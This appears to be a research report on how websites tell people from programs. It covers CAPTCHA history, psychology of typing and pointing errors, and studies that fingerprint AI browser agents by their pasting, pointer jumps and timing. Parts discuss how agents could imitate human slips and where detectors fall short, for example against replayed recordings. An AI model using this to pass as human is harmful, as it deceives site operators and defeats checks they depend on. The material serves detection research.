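# Detecting AI agents online by their errors and timing, and what happens when agents imitate human mistakes

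## How do websites tell people from programs?

Bot detection means deciding whether a website's visitor is a person or a program. A bot is any program that uses a website automatically, such as a search engine's indexer or a program that tries stolen passwords on a bank's login page. Websites began using puzzles to block bots in the late 1990s. As programs got better at the puzzles, many sites turned to behavioural verification, which means judging whether a visitor is a person from how they move, type, scroll, pause and correct themselves. People do these things irregularly and make mistakes, whereas older bots mostly did not.

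Two developments complicate the method. First, AI agents now work in the same browsers that people use. In these programs, a language model reads web pages, decides what to do and acts through the browser. Second, software can produce mistakes, delays or rough style on purpose to seem human, a practice called simulated imperfection in this report.

### Why sites care, and how much traffic comes from bots

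In November 1999, the technology site Slashdot ran an online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times. Students at MIT wrote their own the next day, and MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032, with every other school below 1,000. *CAPTCHA*, a 2003 paper by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, gives this poll as its first example of why a site might want to admit only people. Another example is free email, where bots were opening thousands of accounts a minute.

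Websites now have more reasons to tell people from programs. Researchers who pay people to answer online surveys lose both money and data when a program answers instead. Shops and publishers worry about scraping, the bulk copying of prices or text, and banks worry about credential stuffing, in which a program tries stolen passwords one after another. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports figures from DataDome, a company that sells protection against bots. On its customers' sites between July 2025 and June 2026, scraping made up 70.9 percent of the bot traffic that DataDome considered malicious, and credential stuffing made up 6.7 percent. Fake account creation and payment fraud each made up 0.6 percent or less. Traffic volume is a poor guide to harm, because a fraudulent payment needs only a few requests while a scraper makes millions.

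Estimates of total bot traffic differ by a factor of two. Cloudflare, whose network sits between websites and their visitors, put bots at 57.4 percent of web traffic in the week ending June 5, 2026. Cloudflare Radar's *Worldwide Overview* defines this measure as the share of requests for HTML pages, and a bot requests many more pages than a person does. Cloudflare also has an interest in the figure because it sells bot filtering and is building a market in which AI companies pay publishers for access, as Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear describe in *Content Independence Day, one year on*. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, two IBM specialists caution that much of the count is probably ordinary scraping and indexing, and that a single question to a research agent can set off some 20 searches.

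Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) puts automated traffic at just over 53 percent for 2025, while DataDome's figure is about 26.5 percent. DataDome counts only its own customers' traffic, and for many of those customers another company's filter has already removed some bots. No provider sees the whole web, as an analyst points out in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026). There is also no standard way to count automated traffic.

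AI agents are still a small part of any of these totals. DataDome puts them at 1.25 percent of requests, and even that seems to include the crawlers that collect text for language models. But their share is growing, including on sensitive pages. Rijo reports that requests from AI tools to login pages on DataDome's network rose more than eightfold between January and June 2026. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a further 41.5 percent rise in DataDome's AI agent traffic in the third quarter.

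### From distorted text to a score in the background

A CAPTCHA is an automated test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Von Ahn and colleagues trace the idea to their own work in 2000, though the search engine AltaVista already had a similar test working, which asked visitors to read slightly distorted characters. Yahoo adopted a distorted-word test from the Carnegie Mellon group for its email sign-ups.

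The 2003 paper defined the idea precisely with three numbers, α, β and η. At least a fraction α of people must pass the test with a probability greater than β. Any program that passes with a probability greater than η must amount to a solution to a problem that AI researchers agree is hard. The test's security depends on the gap between β and η. If there is a gap, repeating the test widens it. For example, a program that passes one test in ten passes two in a row only once in a hundred tries. People sometimes fail too, so the site has to choose how many tests to set and how many failures to allow. Repetition doesn't help once programs do as well as people.

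The inventors of the distorted-word test assumed that people had a perceptual skill that programs lacked, but they did not expect this difference to last. They noted that many AI researchers thought programs would eventually solve all such problems, and they regarded such solutions as a gain for AI. They also recognized that "people" was too broad a category, since success could depend on a person's first language or eyesight.

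Programs caught up with people at reading distorted text within about a decade. Shet (2014) wrote in *Are you a robot?*, Google's announcement of a new version of reCAPTCHA, that AI could read even the hardest distorted text with 99.8 percent accuracy. The announcement described two responses. One was an image grid in which the visitor picks out all the photos of cats or turkeys. This test still assumed that people were more skilled than programs, but at recognising objects instead of reading. The other was a box marked "I'm not a robot". Ticking a box takes no skill, so Google relied on a risk analysis of the visitor's whole engagement with the test, before, during and after the click. Visitors got a puzzle only if the analysis was unsure about them. In one week, more than 60 percent of WordPress's reCAPTCHA traffic went through without one.

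The checkbox relied on how people act rather than on what they can do. Google then made the test less visible. The Next Web's *Google’s security AI is now so smart it doesn’t need to ask* (2017) describes a version that let most visitors through without a visible test, and Liu (2018), in *Introducing reCAPTCHA v3*, presented one that never interrupts anybody. It uses invisible scoring, which means it rates how suspicious an interaction is in the background. The website chooses the lowest acceptable score and what happens to visitors who fall below it, such as having a code sent to their phone. Google advised sites to install it on many pages, because the pattern of a whole session (everything one visitor does on a site during one visit) is more informative than a single click. The method depends on people's behavior over a session differing measurably from a bot's, and on sites being able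 to tolerate some wrong guesses because a further check is available.

Von Ahn's group insisted that the code of a CAPTCHA be public and that its security not depend on secrecy, but Google does not publish how reCAPTCHA computes its score. United Nations University's *CAPTCHAs losing ground to AI* lists mouse movements and clicks among the data that reCAPTCHA collects, along with the IP address, browsing history and whether the visitor is logged in, but outsiders cannot tell from this list how much weight a mouse movement carries. The purpose has also narrowed. Google's announcements contrast human users with "abusive" bots, which leaves out an agent that a customer has sent to buy a ticket.

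Websites still use puzzles as a fallback, on the premise that people can solve them more easily than programs can. UC Irvine's *New Findings on CAPTCHAs Attract Worldwide Attention* (2023) describes a study in which 1,400 people solved 14,000 CAPTCHAs, and the results suggested that bots outperform humans.

### What a site can record while someone fills in a form

Suppose someone at home opens a ticket shop's registration page on a laptop, types a name and an email address, gets the address wrong, fixes it and presses the button. The shop can use four kinds of evidence about this visitor.

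The shop's server receives network data before the form appears. It records the IP address and can look up whether the connection comes from a home broadband provider or a data centre. It can count how many pages have been requested from that address in the past hour. It can also note how the browser set up the encrypted connection, since different programs do this in slightly different ways.

When the page loads, a script reads the browser fingerprint, which is the set of technical properties that a browser reveals, such as screen size, fonts and operating system. Our visitor's properties fit together as they would on any laptop of that make. A combination that no real device has would be a warning sign.

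The same script can look for automation traces, which are signs left by the software controlling a browser rather than by the choices of whoever is using it. Browsers have a standard property that is set to "true" when a program is in control. Some control programs also leave objects with recognisable names in the page's memory. Our visitor's browser shows none of these traces.

Finally, the script records the visitor's behaviour. It logs the pointer's positions on its way to the name field, the time of each key press and release, the scroll down to the terms, and a pause of a few seconds. It also logs a slip in the email address: the visitor types two letters in the wrong order, types three more before noticing, presses backspace five times, and retypes the ending. One slip on one form is far too little to build an error profile, but with enough such events a site could record the kinds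 of mistakes someone makes, how often, in what circumstances, and what they do next.

Behaviour is the only one of the four that concerns what the visitor does. The other three describe equipment, so if the laptop's owner lets an agent use the browser, the IP address and nearly all of the fingerprint stay the same.

### How many sites look, and how many act on it

In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) sent automated browsers to the homepages of the 10,000 most popular websites in February and March 2026 and recorded which browser properties the sites' scripts looked up. They visited each site with Chromium and Firefox, each with and without a visible window. Of the 7,944 sites with usable data, 46 percent looked up at least one property whose only purpose is to reveal automation, and 34 percent looked up the standard "true" or "false" property. Some sites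 still checked for control programs that nobody maintains any more. Cloudflare's Turnstile, which works mostly without puzzles, was the sixth most common outside script, on 794 sites, and reCAPTCHA was on 398.

Far fewer sites turned the visitor away. Chromium running without a window, the most conspicuous of the four set-ups, was blocked by 15.2 percent of sites, and the other three by about 7 percent each. Blocking varied widely with the company that hosts or shields the site. Of the sites behind Cloudflare, 37 percent blocked at least one set-up, compared with 5 percent of those on Google's network. Osmonbekov misreads the 7 to 15 percent as detectors misfiring on real traffic. Every visitor in the study was an automated browser, so the rates don't measure how often sites wrongly block people.

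DataDome's own test gave a similar result. In June 2026 the company sent ten kinds of test bot to the homepages of 21,491 popular sites; 65.3 percent of the sites let all ten through and 2.4 percent stopped them all. DataDome sells protection against bots, so it has an interest in this finding, but the independent Bamberg figures make it credible. Both tests covered only homepages, where a shop has little reason to refuse anyone, and sites may well be stricter at the login or checkout. Gundelach and colleagues also could not observe analysis that runs on a site's own servers, including behavioural analysis, so it remains unknown how many sites score movement and typing.

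### How an AI agent fills in the same form

A traditional bot follows a fixed script, which its author wrote after looking at the registration page. For example, the script puts text into the field called "email", then presses the button called "submit". If the shop renames the field or adds a question, the script either stops or continues and fills in the form incorrectly.

An agent works in a loop, which Google's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, sets out step by step. The program that runs the agent sends the language model the user's request together with a screenshot of the current screen. The model replies with an action, such as a click, a scroll or a keystroke. The program carries out the action, takes a new screenshot and sends that to the model, and so on until the task is finished. In an example from Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the model's reply consists of a left click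 at the coordinates 512, 742 and then a request for a fresh screenshot. (Some agents read the page's underlying text instead of a picture. The loop is the same.)

An AI agent chooses each step from what is on the page, so a renamed field may not stop it. It can also misread a label, put the surname in the wrong box, get an error message and try again. Agents therefore have their own pattern of errors, whereas a script mostly either works or breaks.

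In the example click, the model supplies only a point on the screen, not a route to it. The software that executes the click determines whether the pointer moves there or jumps there, and the pause beforehand depends partly on how long the model takes to answer. The behaviour the shop logs therefore reflects both the model's decisions and the way the software carries them out. Research on this combination is recent. *FP-Agent* (2026), which examines the browser fingerprints and behaviour of seven agents, describes no earlier systematic work on the question. Some agents identify themselves with a cryptographic signature on their requests, so the site does not need to detect them.

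### How to measure a detector

Suppose 900 people and 100 agents fill in the shop's form, and a detector flags 80 of the agents and 18 of the people. Its recall, the share of agents it catches, is 80 percent. Its false positive rate, the share of people it wrongly flags, is 18 out of 900, or 2 percent.

The F1 score is a single figure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a detector both catches most cases and raises few false alarms. It combines recall with precision, the share of flagged visitors who really are agents, here 80 out of 98 or about 82 percent:

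F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.81

All these figures depend on where the shop sets its threshold. If it flags visitors at a lower level of suspicion, it catches more agents but also wrongly flags more people. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a detector gives a random agent a higher suspicion score than a random person, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two agents score 0.9 and 0.4, and three people score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The agent scores higher in five of the six possible agent-person pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

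The F1 score also depends on what share of visitors are agents. If only 10 of the 1,000 visitors are agents, the same detector, with 80 percent recall and 2 percent false positives, flags 8 agents and about 20 people. Most of its flags are now wrong, and its F1 score falls from 0.81 to 0.42. With 500 agents and 500 people, it would score 0.88. An F1 score from a laboratory test with equal numbers of each can therefore be far higher than the same detector would get at a shop with few agents.

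## What is distinctive about the way people move, type and make slips?

Psychologists studied pointing and typing long before websites had a use for the results, mostly to learn how the brain controls the hands. They found that people point and type irregularly, but that the irregularities follow rules.

### Pointing at a button

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Fitts had people tap a stylus back and forth between two metal plates, and varied the width of the plates and the distance between them. The time per movement depended on the ratio of distance to width. Fitts's law, in the form that researchers on computer interfaces mostly use today, is:

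MT = a + b log₂(D/W + 1)

MT is the average movement time, D is the distance to the centre of the target, and W is the target's width. The logarithm measures the difficulty of the movement in bits. The constants a and b depend on the device and the person. The constant a is roughly a fixed delay, and b is the extra time for each bit of difficulty.

Suppose that the pointer is 600 pixels from the ticket shop's "register" button, that the button is 40 pixels wide, and that a is 0.1 seconds and b is 0.15 seconds per bit. D/W + 1 is then 16, so the difficulty is log₂ 16 = 4 bits and the movement takes 0.1 + 0.15 × 4 = 0.7 seconds on average. Halving the button's width raises the difficulty to 4.95 bits and the average time to 0.84 seconds.

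Fitts's law also connects speed with mistakes. People who hurry scatter their clicks more widely, and some miss. To allow for this, researchers often replace W, the button's width, with the width of the band that contains 96 percent of a person's clicks. The band is exactly as wide as the button if the person misses 4 percent of the time, and wider if they miss more often, as if they had been aiming at a bigger button.

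In those 0.7 seconds, the hand first makes a fast, imprecise movement that covers most of the distance and often stops a little short of the button or overshoots it. One or more slower corrections then bring the pointer onto the button. The hand also trembles slightly all the time, at around ten cycles a second, though resting the wrist on a desk hides most of this.

How people move the pointer between clicks depends on what is on the page. People typically look at a place about 0.7 seconds before they move the pointer there. Some leave the pointer alone until they need it, while others run it along the text as they read.

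### The rhythm of typing

A site that logs the times of key presses and releases can measure how long each key stays down (the hold time) and the time from one press to the next (the gap). It can also detect what researchers call rollover, when the typist presses the second key before releasing the first. For example, a visitor typing "th" might press T at 0 milliseconds and H at 90, then release T at 120 and H at 205. The hold times are 120 and 115 milliseconds, the gap is 90, and the presses overlap by 30.

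The largest study of ordinary typing, *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018), used an online test. The researchers worked with a company that sells typing courses and offered the test to visitors to its website for three months. Each volunteer read and memorised 15 sentences one at a time, typing each as quickly and accurately as possible before going on to the next. The sentences were drawn at random from emails and news reports. About 406,000 people began the test and fewer than half finished it. Of those who finished, the researchers removed anyone with an error rate above 25 percent or an obvious interruption, which left 168,960 people.

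Participants typed 52 words a minute on average. They left errors in 1.17 percent of the text, but they had made many more and repaired them: 6.3 percent of their key presses were backspace or delete, or about 2.3 presses per sentence. Even this is an undercount, because people could also select text with the mouse and delete it in one go, which the researchers could not track. The fastest and slowest typists differed in much more than speed:

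| Average | Everyone | Fastest tenth | Slowest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per minute | 52 | 90 | 21 |
| Gap between keys (ms) | 239 | 122 | 481 |
| Gap when the same letter comes twice (ms) | 176 | 145 | 231 |
| Gap when the hands alternate (ms) | 198 | 109 | 409 |
| Hold time (ms) | 116 | 104 | 129 |
| Presses that overlap the one before | 25% | 50% | 8% |
| Presses of backspace or delete | 6.3% | 3.4% | 9.1% |
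| Errors left in the text | 1.2% | 0.7% | 1.8% |

The slowest typists take four times as long as the fastest between one key press and the next, but they hold each key only a quarter longer. Fast typists' average gap between presses is barely longer than their hold time, so they often press the next key before releasing the last one. Such overlaps are less common among slow typists, who usually release a key long before pressing the next.

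The ranking of letter pairs by speed also reverses between fast and slow typists. Fast typists are quickest when the hands alternate, since one hand can get into position while the other types, and a double letter slows them down. Slow typists are much quicker on double letters, probably because they don't have to look for the second key. A delay that is normal for one letter pair and one typist would therefore be odd for another.

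These averages don't describe everybody. Most of the volunteers were young, 68 percent were in the United States, and 72 percent had taken a typing course. They were also copying sentences, whereas someone filling in a form types a name and address from memory. Speed and accuracy also depend on the device. In *How do people type on mobile devices?*, Palin, Feit and colleagues gave 37,370 volunteers a similar task on phones and tablets. Those volunteers typed 36.2 words a minute and left errors in 2.3 percent of the text, about twice the error rate on physical keyboards.

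### Which slips people make

Around 1980 a group of psychologists at the University of California, San Diego, who relied heavily on computer mail, noticed that their colleagues often left typing errors uncorrected. They asked people to save their errors and send them in, and were soon bombarding one another with memos about new ones. Gentner, Grudin and colleagues (1982), in *Studies of Typing from the LNR Typing Research Group*, turned this work into a standard classification. Its main types are:

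| Slip | Intended | Typed |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution (often a neighbouring key) | small | smsll |
| Transposition (two letters swapped) | the | teh |
| Omission | omit | omt |
| Insertion | and | asnd |
| Doubling (the wrong letter doubled) | book | bokk |
| Alternation | these | thses |

People also type the wrong word, such as "there" for "their". Every key press in such a word may be perfect, so the mistake may not show up in a spelling check or a record of timing.

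Some slips offer clues about how typists plan. Typing "bokk" for "book" would be hard to explain if the typist prepared the word as four separate letters. Gentner and colleagues inferred that the mind prepares a single "o" together with an instruction to double a letter, and that the instruction sometimes attaches to the wrong letter. Grudin (1982) argued that swapped letters are errors of performance, because people who type "teh" know how to spell "the" but press the keys in the wrong order.

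Substitutions, where the typist hits one key instead of another, are the slips with the best data. In 1928 Lessenberry published a table of 60,000 typing errors, showing which letter the typist intended and which one they hit. *Error Patterns in Novice and Skilled Transcription Typing* (Grudin, 1983) reanalysed the table and added recordings of six professional typists and of beginners at a local high school. In Lessenberry's table, 43 percent of the errors were on the next key in the same row and 15 percent were on a neighbouring key in the same column. Another 10 percent were on the mirror-image key, typed by the same finger of the other hand, such as D for K.

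When a typist hits a neighbouring key that a different finger normally types, the mistake is usually choosing the wrong finger rather than missing with the right one. Grudin checked such errors on slow-motion video. In 42 of 44 by beginners and 22 of 25 by professionals, the finger that struck the wrong key was the one that normally types it. In "smsll", for example, the ring finger usually hits its own S key when the little finger should have typed A.

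The surrounding letters also affect which slips people make. The beginners' exercise contained the letter K in three words, "stroking", "think" and "know". Students typed D instead of K 45 times in "stroking" and "think" but only once in "know", where the slip produces "dn", a pair of letters that English hardly ever uses. Common letters also replace rarer ones more often than the reverse, even after Grudin adjusted for how often each letter occurs. The professionals' mirror-image errors did not show this preference, but there were only 19 of them.

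Even people with similar levels of skill make different kinds of errors. Among the six professionals, 69 percent of one typist's errors were substitutions, while another's were 75 percent insertions and only 6 percent substitutions. Most of the insertions that Grudin checked on video came from one finger striking two keys. Insertions were the most common error across the professionals, but Dhakal and colleagues found more than twice as many substitutions as insertions when they analysed the errors of 783 of their volunteers in detail. A detector based on professional typists would therefore use the wrong error profile for most visitors.

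### Noticing a slip and repairing it

Typists notice some slips at once because a finger has gone somewhere unexpected, and others only when they look at the screen. The number of letters they type after a slip roughly indicates the delay. The visitor in the ticket shop typed three more letters before stopping, which takes about 0.7 seconds at the average gap of 239 milliseconds. The repair depends on how far the typist has got. Someone who stops at once needs one backspace, while someone who notices a sentence later may go back with the mouse.

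Rabbitt (1966) measured how people's speed changes around a mistake. Participants responded to a continuous series of signals, with four possible responses in one task and ten in two others. Both their errors and the responses that corrected them were 100 to 150 milliseconds faster than equivalent correct responses. The first correct response after a correction was slower than usual. Psychologists call this post-error slowing, and later experiments have found it in many other tasks.

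People slow down after an error, apparently out of caution but perhaps also because the error has disrupted their processing. They are less accurate afterward even when an experiment gives them ample time to respond, and their next slip tends to repeat the last one.

Psychologists are less sure what happens before an error. Rabbitt found that responses just before an error were no faster or slower than average. *The time course of an error*, a conference abstract, reports that response times on neighbouring trials were strongly correlated in the run-up to an error, and that this correlation broke down at the error and then gradually recovered. A matched group who made no error did not show this pattern. These studies used laboratory tasks with a few buttons and a steady stream of signals, so the exact figures may not apply to someone filling in a form.

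### Why random errors don't resemble human ones

A program that got one letter in a hundred wrong, picking both the place and the replacement at random, would have an error rate close to what people leave in their text, but little else about its typing would match theirs. If it chose evenly among the letters, only about 7 percent of its wrong letters would be next to the right one in the same row, compared with 43 percent in Lessenberry's table. It would be as likely to get the first letter of a word wrong ("dnow" for "know") as the last ("thind" for "think"). Its wrong key presses would take as long as its right ones, and a mistake would not change the timing of the next key.

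Random delays have the same weakness. The gaps between people's keystrokes vary widely, depending on the pair of letters, which hands type them and how fast the person types in general. A program that drew every gap from the same range could match the average and the spread and still get the timing of double letters wrong.

How much of this a website can use depends on how much a visitor types. Someone who enters 40 characters at the average rate in Dhakal's study makes about 47 key presses, of which three are backspace or delete. The site then has 46 gaps between presses to analyse, but perhaps only one or two slips. Grudin needed hundreds of errors, and Lessenberry's table had tens of thousands. On a single form, timing is therefore much more informative than the choice of wrong letters.

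Adding random noise is also the crudest way to imitate human imperfection. Human errors follow patterns, which makes them harder to imitate, but software can learn such patterns from recordings of people.

### From recognising a user to detecting a bot

Telegraph operators could recognise colleagues by their rhythm in Morse code. Computer security researchers applied the same idea to keyboards, and later to the mouse, to check that the person using an account was its owner. They called these methods keystroke dynamics and mouse dynamics. A bank, for example, could record how a customer usually types a password and flag a login with the right password but a different rhythm. *Mouse Dynamics Behavioral Biometrics* (2022), a survey that covers work as far back as 1897, recommends mouse movements for this purpose because they are hard for an impostor to imitate. Some studies have reported accuracies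 of up to 95 percent from mouse movements at login, and up to 98 percent from movement and typing together.

To detect a bot, a site needs measurements that are similar across people but different for programs, whereas a bank trying to recognise a customer needs measurements that differ between people and stay the same for each person. Hold time, for example, varies so little between people that it barely helps identify who is typing, but a program that released every key the instant it pressed it would stand out immediately.

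The same recordings of people typing can be used both to tell typists apart and to imitate them. Dhakal and colleagues suggested that their data could help research on identifying users, and they showed that the timing of 38 common letter pairs was enough to sort people into eight groups with different habits. *BeCAPTCHA-Type* (DeAlcala, Morales and colleagues, 2023) used a dataset of 136 million keystrokes to produce artificial typing and trained bot detectors on it.

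*BeCAPTCHA-Mouse* (Acien, Morales and colleagues, 2020), an earlier project from the same research circle, did this for the mouse. It combined about 5,000 movements by 58 people, who had clicked on eight buttons in turn, with 10,000 artificial movements of ten kinds. The detector breaks each movement into overlapping strokes. Human movements typically have large strokes at the start, when the hand accelerates and brakes, and small ones near the target, when it makes fine corrections. The detector summarises the strokes in 37 numbers, such as the average size of the strokes in each half of the movement.

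The detector could distinguish people from programs using a single movement, with an average accuracy of 93 percent. Short movements were harder to classify because they contain less acceleration and correction to measure. Accuracy rose to about 99 percent when six simpler measures, such as duration and average speed, were added and the training data included all eight movements. The artificial movements that looked most human to the researchers were not the hardest to detect.

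Another experiment by Acien and colleagues, more relevant to imitation, showed that their detector needed examples of fake movements as well as human ones. When they trained it on human movements alone, it had to flag anything that looked unlike them, and it was right only 59.9 percent of the time. A detector that used the same measures but had also trained on artificial movements was right 98.2 percent of the time. However, the researchers used the same ten kinds of fake for training and testing, so the 98.2 percent doesn't show how well the detector would recognize a new kind.

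*How Effective Is Mouse Dynamics Against Web Bots?* (2026), a more recent study in *IEEE Access*, tested a wider range of bots. It used recordings from two websites that the researchers had built, and compared three defences: machine-learning models of movement, a comparison with earlier recordings, and simple rules about where and how visitors click. Some bots used artificial movements, while others replayed recordings of real people, made either on the same site or on the other one.

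A model trained on labelled examples detected all the artificial movements. It also caught most of the recordings from the other site, because the two sites' tasks differed in complexity and so the movements didn't suit the page. Models trained without labels struggled with these recordings, much as the detector trained only on people had in 2020, but simple click rules worked well against the recordings.

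Replayed recordings from the same site are harder for any model of human movement to detect, because a real person made the movements on that page. Comparing each visit with earlier ones worked. The comparison used dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses two recordings in time to see whether they follow the same course. If a visitor's movements match an old recording too closely, they are probably a replay. The study concludes that "no single technique is a silver-bullet". Its perfect score was for artificial movements on two purpose-built sites, and an AI agent is a different kind of visitor because it doesn't replay a person's movements or necessarily try to look human.

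## How do current AI agents give themselves away?

Companies build AI agents to finish tasks, most of which don't require typing or pointing like a person. The seven agents tested in *FP-Agent*, as shipped, did little or nothing to seem human. A commercial filter still stopped only one of them, but a classifier that analysed their behaviour recognised all seven.

### Seven agents and 56 students on a test site

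Three researchers at the University of California, Davis, built a website that recorded every key press, click, pointer movement and scroll. Each visitor got a private copy at a random address, so the researchers always knew whose data they had. They chose five commercial agents: Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and OpenAI's Atlas browser and ChatGPT Agent. They also included two open-source agents, Browser Use and Skyvern. ChatGPT Agent and Manus run on remote servers, and the other five run on the user's own computer.

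Agents and undergraduates did the same three tasks. The first was to book a flight by filling in a multi-page form with a date picker and menus. The second was to search a shop for keyboards, filter out those over $50 and put the first three in the cart. The third was to read a forum thread about chatbots and post a summary as a reply. Each agent did 1,000 runs, split across the tasks. The 56 undergraduates worked on their own computers for course credit and produced 546 sessions. The agents completed every task, usually within three minutes, so they couldn't be identified by their failures.

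The researchers turned each session into 418 measures of the browser and 50 of behaviour, such as the average hold time and the spread of scroll distances. They trained a classifier on 80 percent of the sessions to distinguish people from agents and identify each agent, then tested it on the rest. Its F1 score was 0.82 with the browser fingerprint alone and 0.9994 with behaviour alone, and it made no mistakes with both.

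Most of the errors in classifying by browser fingerprint involved Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome, which had the same fingerprint when they ran on the same Mac. No student shared a fingerprint with an agent, but the students used their own computers. An agent running on a customer's laptop has nearly the same fingerprint as the customer, so browser fingerprints would probably be less useful on a real site than the 0.82 suggests.

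### Typing, pointing and scrolling

The agents enter text in a field in several ways. In this table, the pause is the time from releasing one key to pressing the next.

| Visitor | How text gets into a field | Average pause (ms) | Average hold time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | Pasted | – | – |
| Comet | Pasted | – | 3.0 (shortcut keys only) |
| ChatGPT Agent | Pasted with Ctrl+V | – | 66.6 (shortcut keys only) |
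| Claude for Chrome | Filled in directly; typed when told to | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Browser Use | Typed | 5.3 | 10.2 |
| Skyvern | Filled in directly, except the last 20 characters | 9.5 | 11.3 |
| Manus | Typed | 1.4 | 52.9 |
| Students | Typed | 120.4 | 97.5 |

The most informative measure was whether a session contained a paste. ChatGPT Agent used Ctrl+V even when its browser reported that it was running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V. When Claude for Chrome filled in a field, the page normally registered only that the value had changed, which is even less evidence than a paste leaves. The forum task told every agent to type its reply rather than paste it, but only Claude changed its method. Outside a laboratory, people also paste addresses or let a password manager fill them in, so a site that treated every paste as a sign of an agent would wrongly flag many customers.

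The agents that did type were far too fast. At the averages in the table, 40 characters would take a student almost nine seconds, Browser Use 0.6 seconds and Claude 0.06 seconds. Manus held each key for about half as long as the students did, which is less conspicuous, but its hold times hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.5 milliseconds compared with 27 for the students. The students also often pressed one key before releasing the last, as fast typists do, but the classifier worked without measuring this overlap.

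An agent's source code is not a reliable guide to the typing speed a site will record. Browser Use's code specifies a longer pause and a shorter hold time than the site recorded. The researchers think the browser held back some keystroke events and then processed them in bursts. The recorded timing therefore depends partly on how busy the visitor's browser is.

The pointer gave an even simpler clue. An agent's pointer jumped to the place it clicked, leaving no path to measure, so the site recorded a single movement event there, followed immediately by the press and release of the button. A person's pointer produces a stream of positions on the way to a click, and the range of curvature in that path was the second most informative measure.

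The agents also scrolled in steps. Skyvern and Manus often jumped straight to the part of the page they needed and stopped at the same positions in run after run. They may have read the page's code and known where everything was. Atlas, Claude, Comet and ChatGPT Agent made a series of shorter jumps, as an agent would if it had to look at a new screenshot after each one. Browser Use did both. The students mostly scrolled further and for longer than the agents, and the duration of their scrolls varied more. But ChatGPT Agent exceeded the students' averages for both distance and duration, so a rule that agents scroll less than people would have missed it.

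### Similar numbers of deletions, for different reasons

Two of the seven agents deleted text about as often as the students did, so a site can't assume that agents never press backspace, even though they don't hit the wrong key by accident. Backspace and delete made up 7 percent of Manus's key presses and 2 percent of Skyvern's, compared with 6.3 percent among the volunteers in Dhakal and colleagues' typing study.

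The agents deleted text for reasons other than correcting typing slips. The researchers found in Manus's event logs that the agent pressed delete before filling in a field, apparently to clear any existing text. They did not see it delete anything it had typed. Skyvern typed an entry, deleted all of it, then typed another version with the same meaning, perhaps because its language model had produced several versions and the program was trying them in turn. The number of deletions was roughly proportional to the number of text fields, whereas a person's slips depend mainly on how much they type.

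The human visitor to the ticket shop swapped two letters in an email address, noticed, and went back to fix them. Of the AI agents, Manus would press delete before typing anything, and Skyvern might enter a whole name, delete it and enter it in another form. All three sessions contain deletions, but only the person was correcting a slip, and they kept most of what they had typed.

The circumstances of a correction are therefore more informative than the number of corrections. To use them, a site would have to record what came just before the deletion, how much of the entry was deleted, what replaced it, and whether the next few key presses were slower than usual. The Davis classifier used only the number of deletions and their share of key presses. The number ranked 32nd in importance, and the share contributed nothing. The researchers worked out the agents' reasons for deleting text afterwards,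 and plausibly assumed that the students were fixing mistakes or rewording. They did not test a detector that used the circumstances of each correction, so how much this would improve detection is unknown.

### Six agents on awkward pages

*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) also found that behaviour identified agents better than technical data did. The researchers ran six agents 30 times each. Three of them, AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, used the same OpenAI model. The other three were the computer-controlling agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which the researchers call Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Thirty people did the same tasks, and three traditional crawlers, which collect pages by following links, made 30 visits each.

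The seven test pages were deliberately awkward. Three had an email field and a button, and two of these pages looked identical, but only one worked. The other four had a panel to scroll, a button that appeared only when the pointer hovered over a certain area, a quiz whose answer buttons had misleading labels in the page's code, and a button that took 1.5 to 3 seconds to respond.

The researchers trained a separate classifier on each kind of evidence. These are the F1 scores:

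| Evidence | Average over visitor types | People only |
|---|---|---|
| How the browser set up the encrypted connection | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Information sent with each page request | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Timing of requests | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Behaviour on the page | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last row leaves out the crawlers because they don't run the script that records behaviour. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT looked almost the same in the network data, and the classifiers that used only those data never identified Gemini correctly. The three agents' behaviour differed enough to tell them apart.

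The perfect score and the high scores for people probably have explanations that wouldn't apply to an ordinary site. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the page with the slow button in all 30 runs, and only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the hidden button. The 108 behavioural measures included which pages a visitor opened and which tasks they completed, so the classifier could have sorted visitors partly by these habits, but a normal shop has no such pages. The participants also used the researchers' laptop, to protect their privacy, so the scores of 0.97 and 0.95 may show how well the classifiers recognised that laptop.

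The Davis and Amherst results differ on how agents enter text. In the Davis test, Claude for Chrome filled in fields directly unless told to type, and ChatGPT Agent pasted. In the test by Kang and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Claude and ChatGPT entered text one character at a time, pressing roughly 40 to 70 keys per session. They also moved the pointer more than 150 pixels on the email pages, although distance alone doesn't show whether its path looked human. Skyvern, by contrast, typed the ends of its entries in the Davis test but pressed almost no keys in the Amherst test. The two groups tested different products and versions, so a finding about "Claude" or "Skyvern" applies only to the version tested.

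Browser Use varied more between runs than the other agents did. Kang and colleagues suggest that it sometimes filled in a field wrongly and had to redo it because the number it used to refer to the field was out of date. Agents that refer to page elements by number often have this problem. If the explanation is right, the agent was making and correcting real mistakes, but they were caused by changes in the page rather than by typing errors.

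### Slow between actions, fast within them

A person filling in a form is busy most of the time, moving the pointer, reading and typing. An agent often does nothing visible while its model chooses the next action, then carries it out almost instantly. Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites, reports gaps of two to three seconds between mouse events in agent sessions. In the Amherst test, ChatGPT similarly sent short bursts of requests between long pauses.

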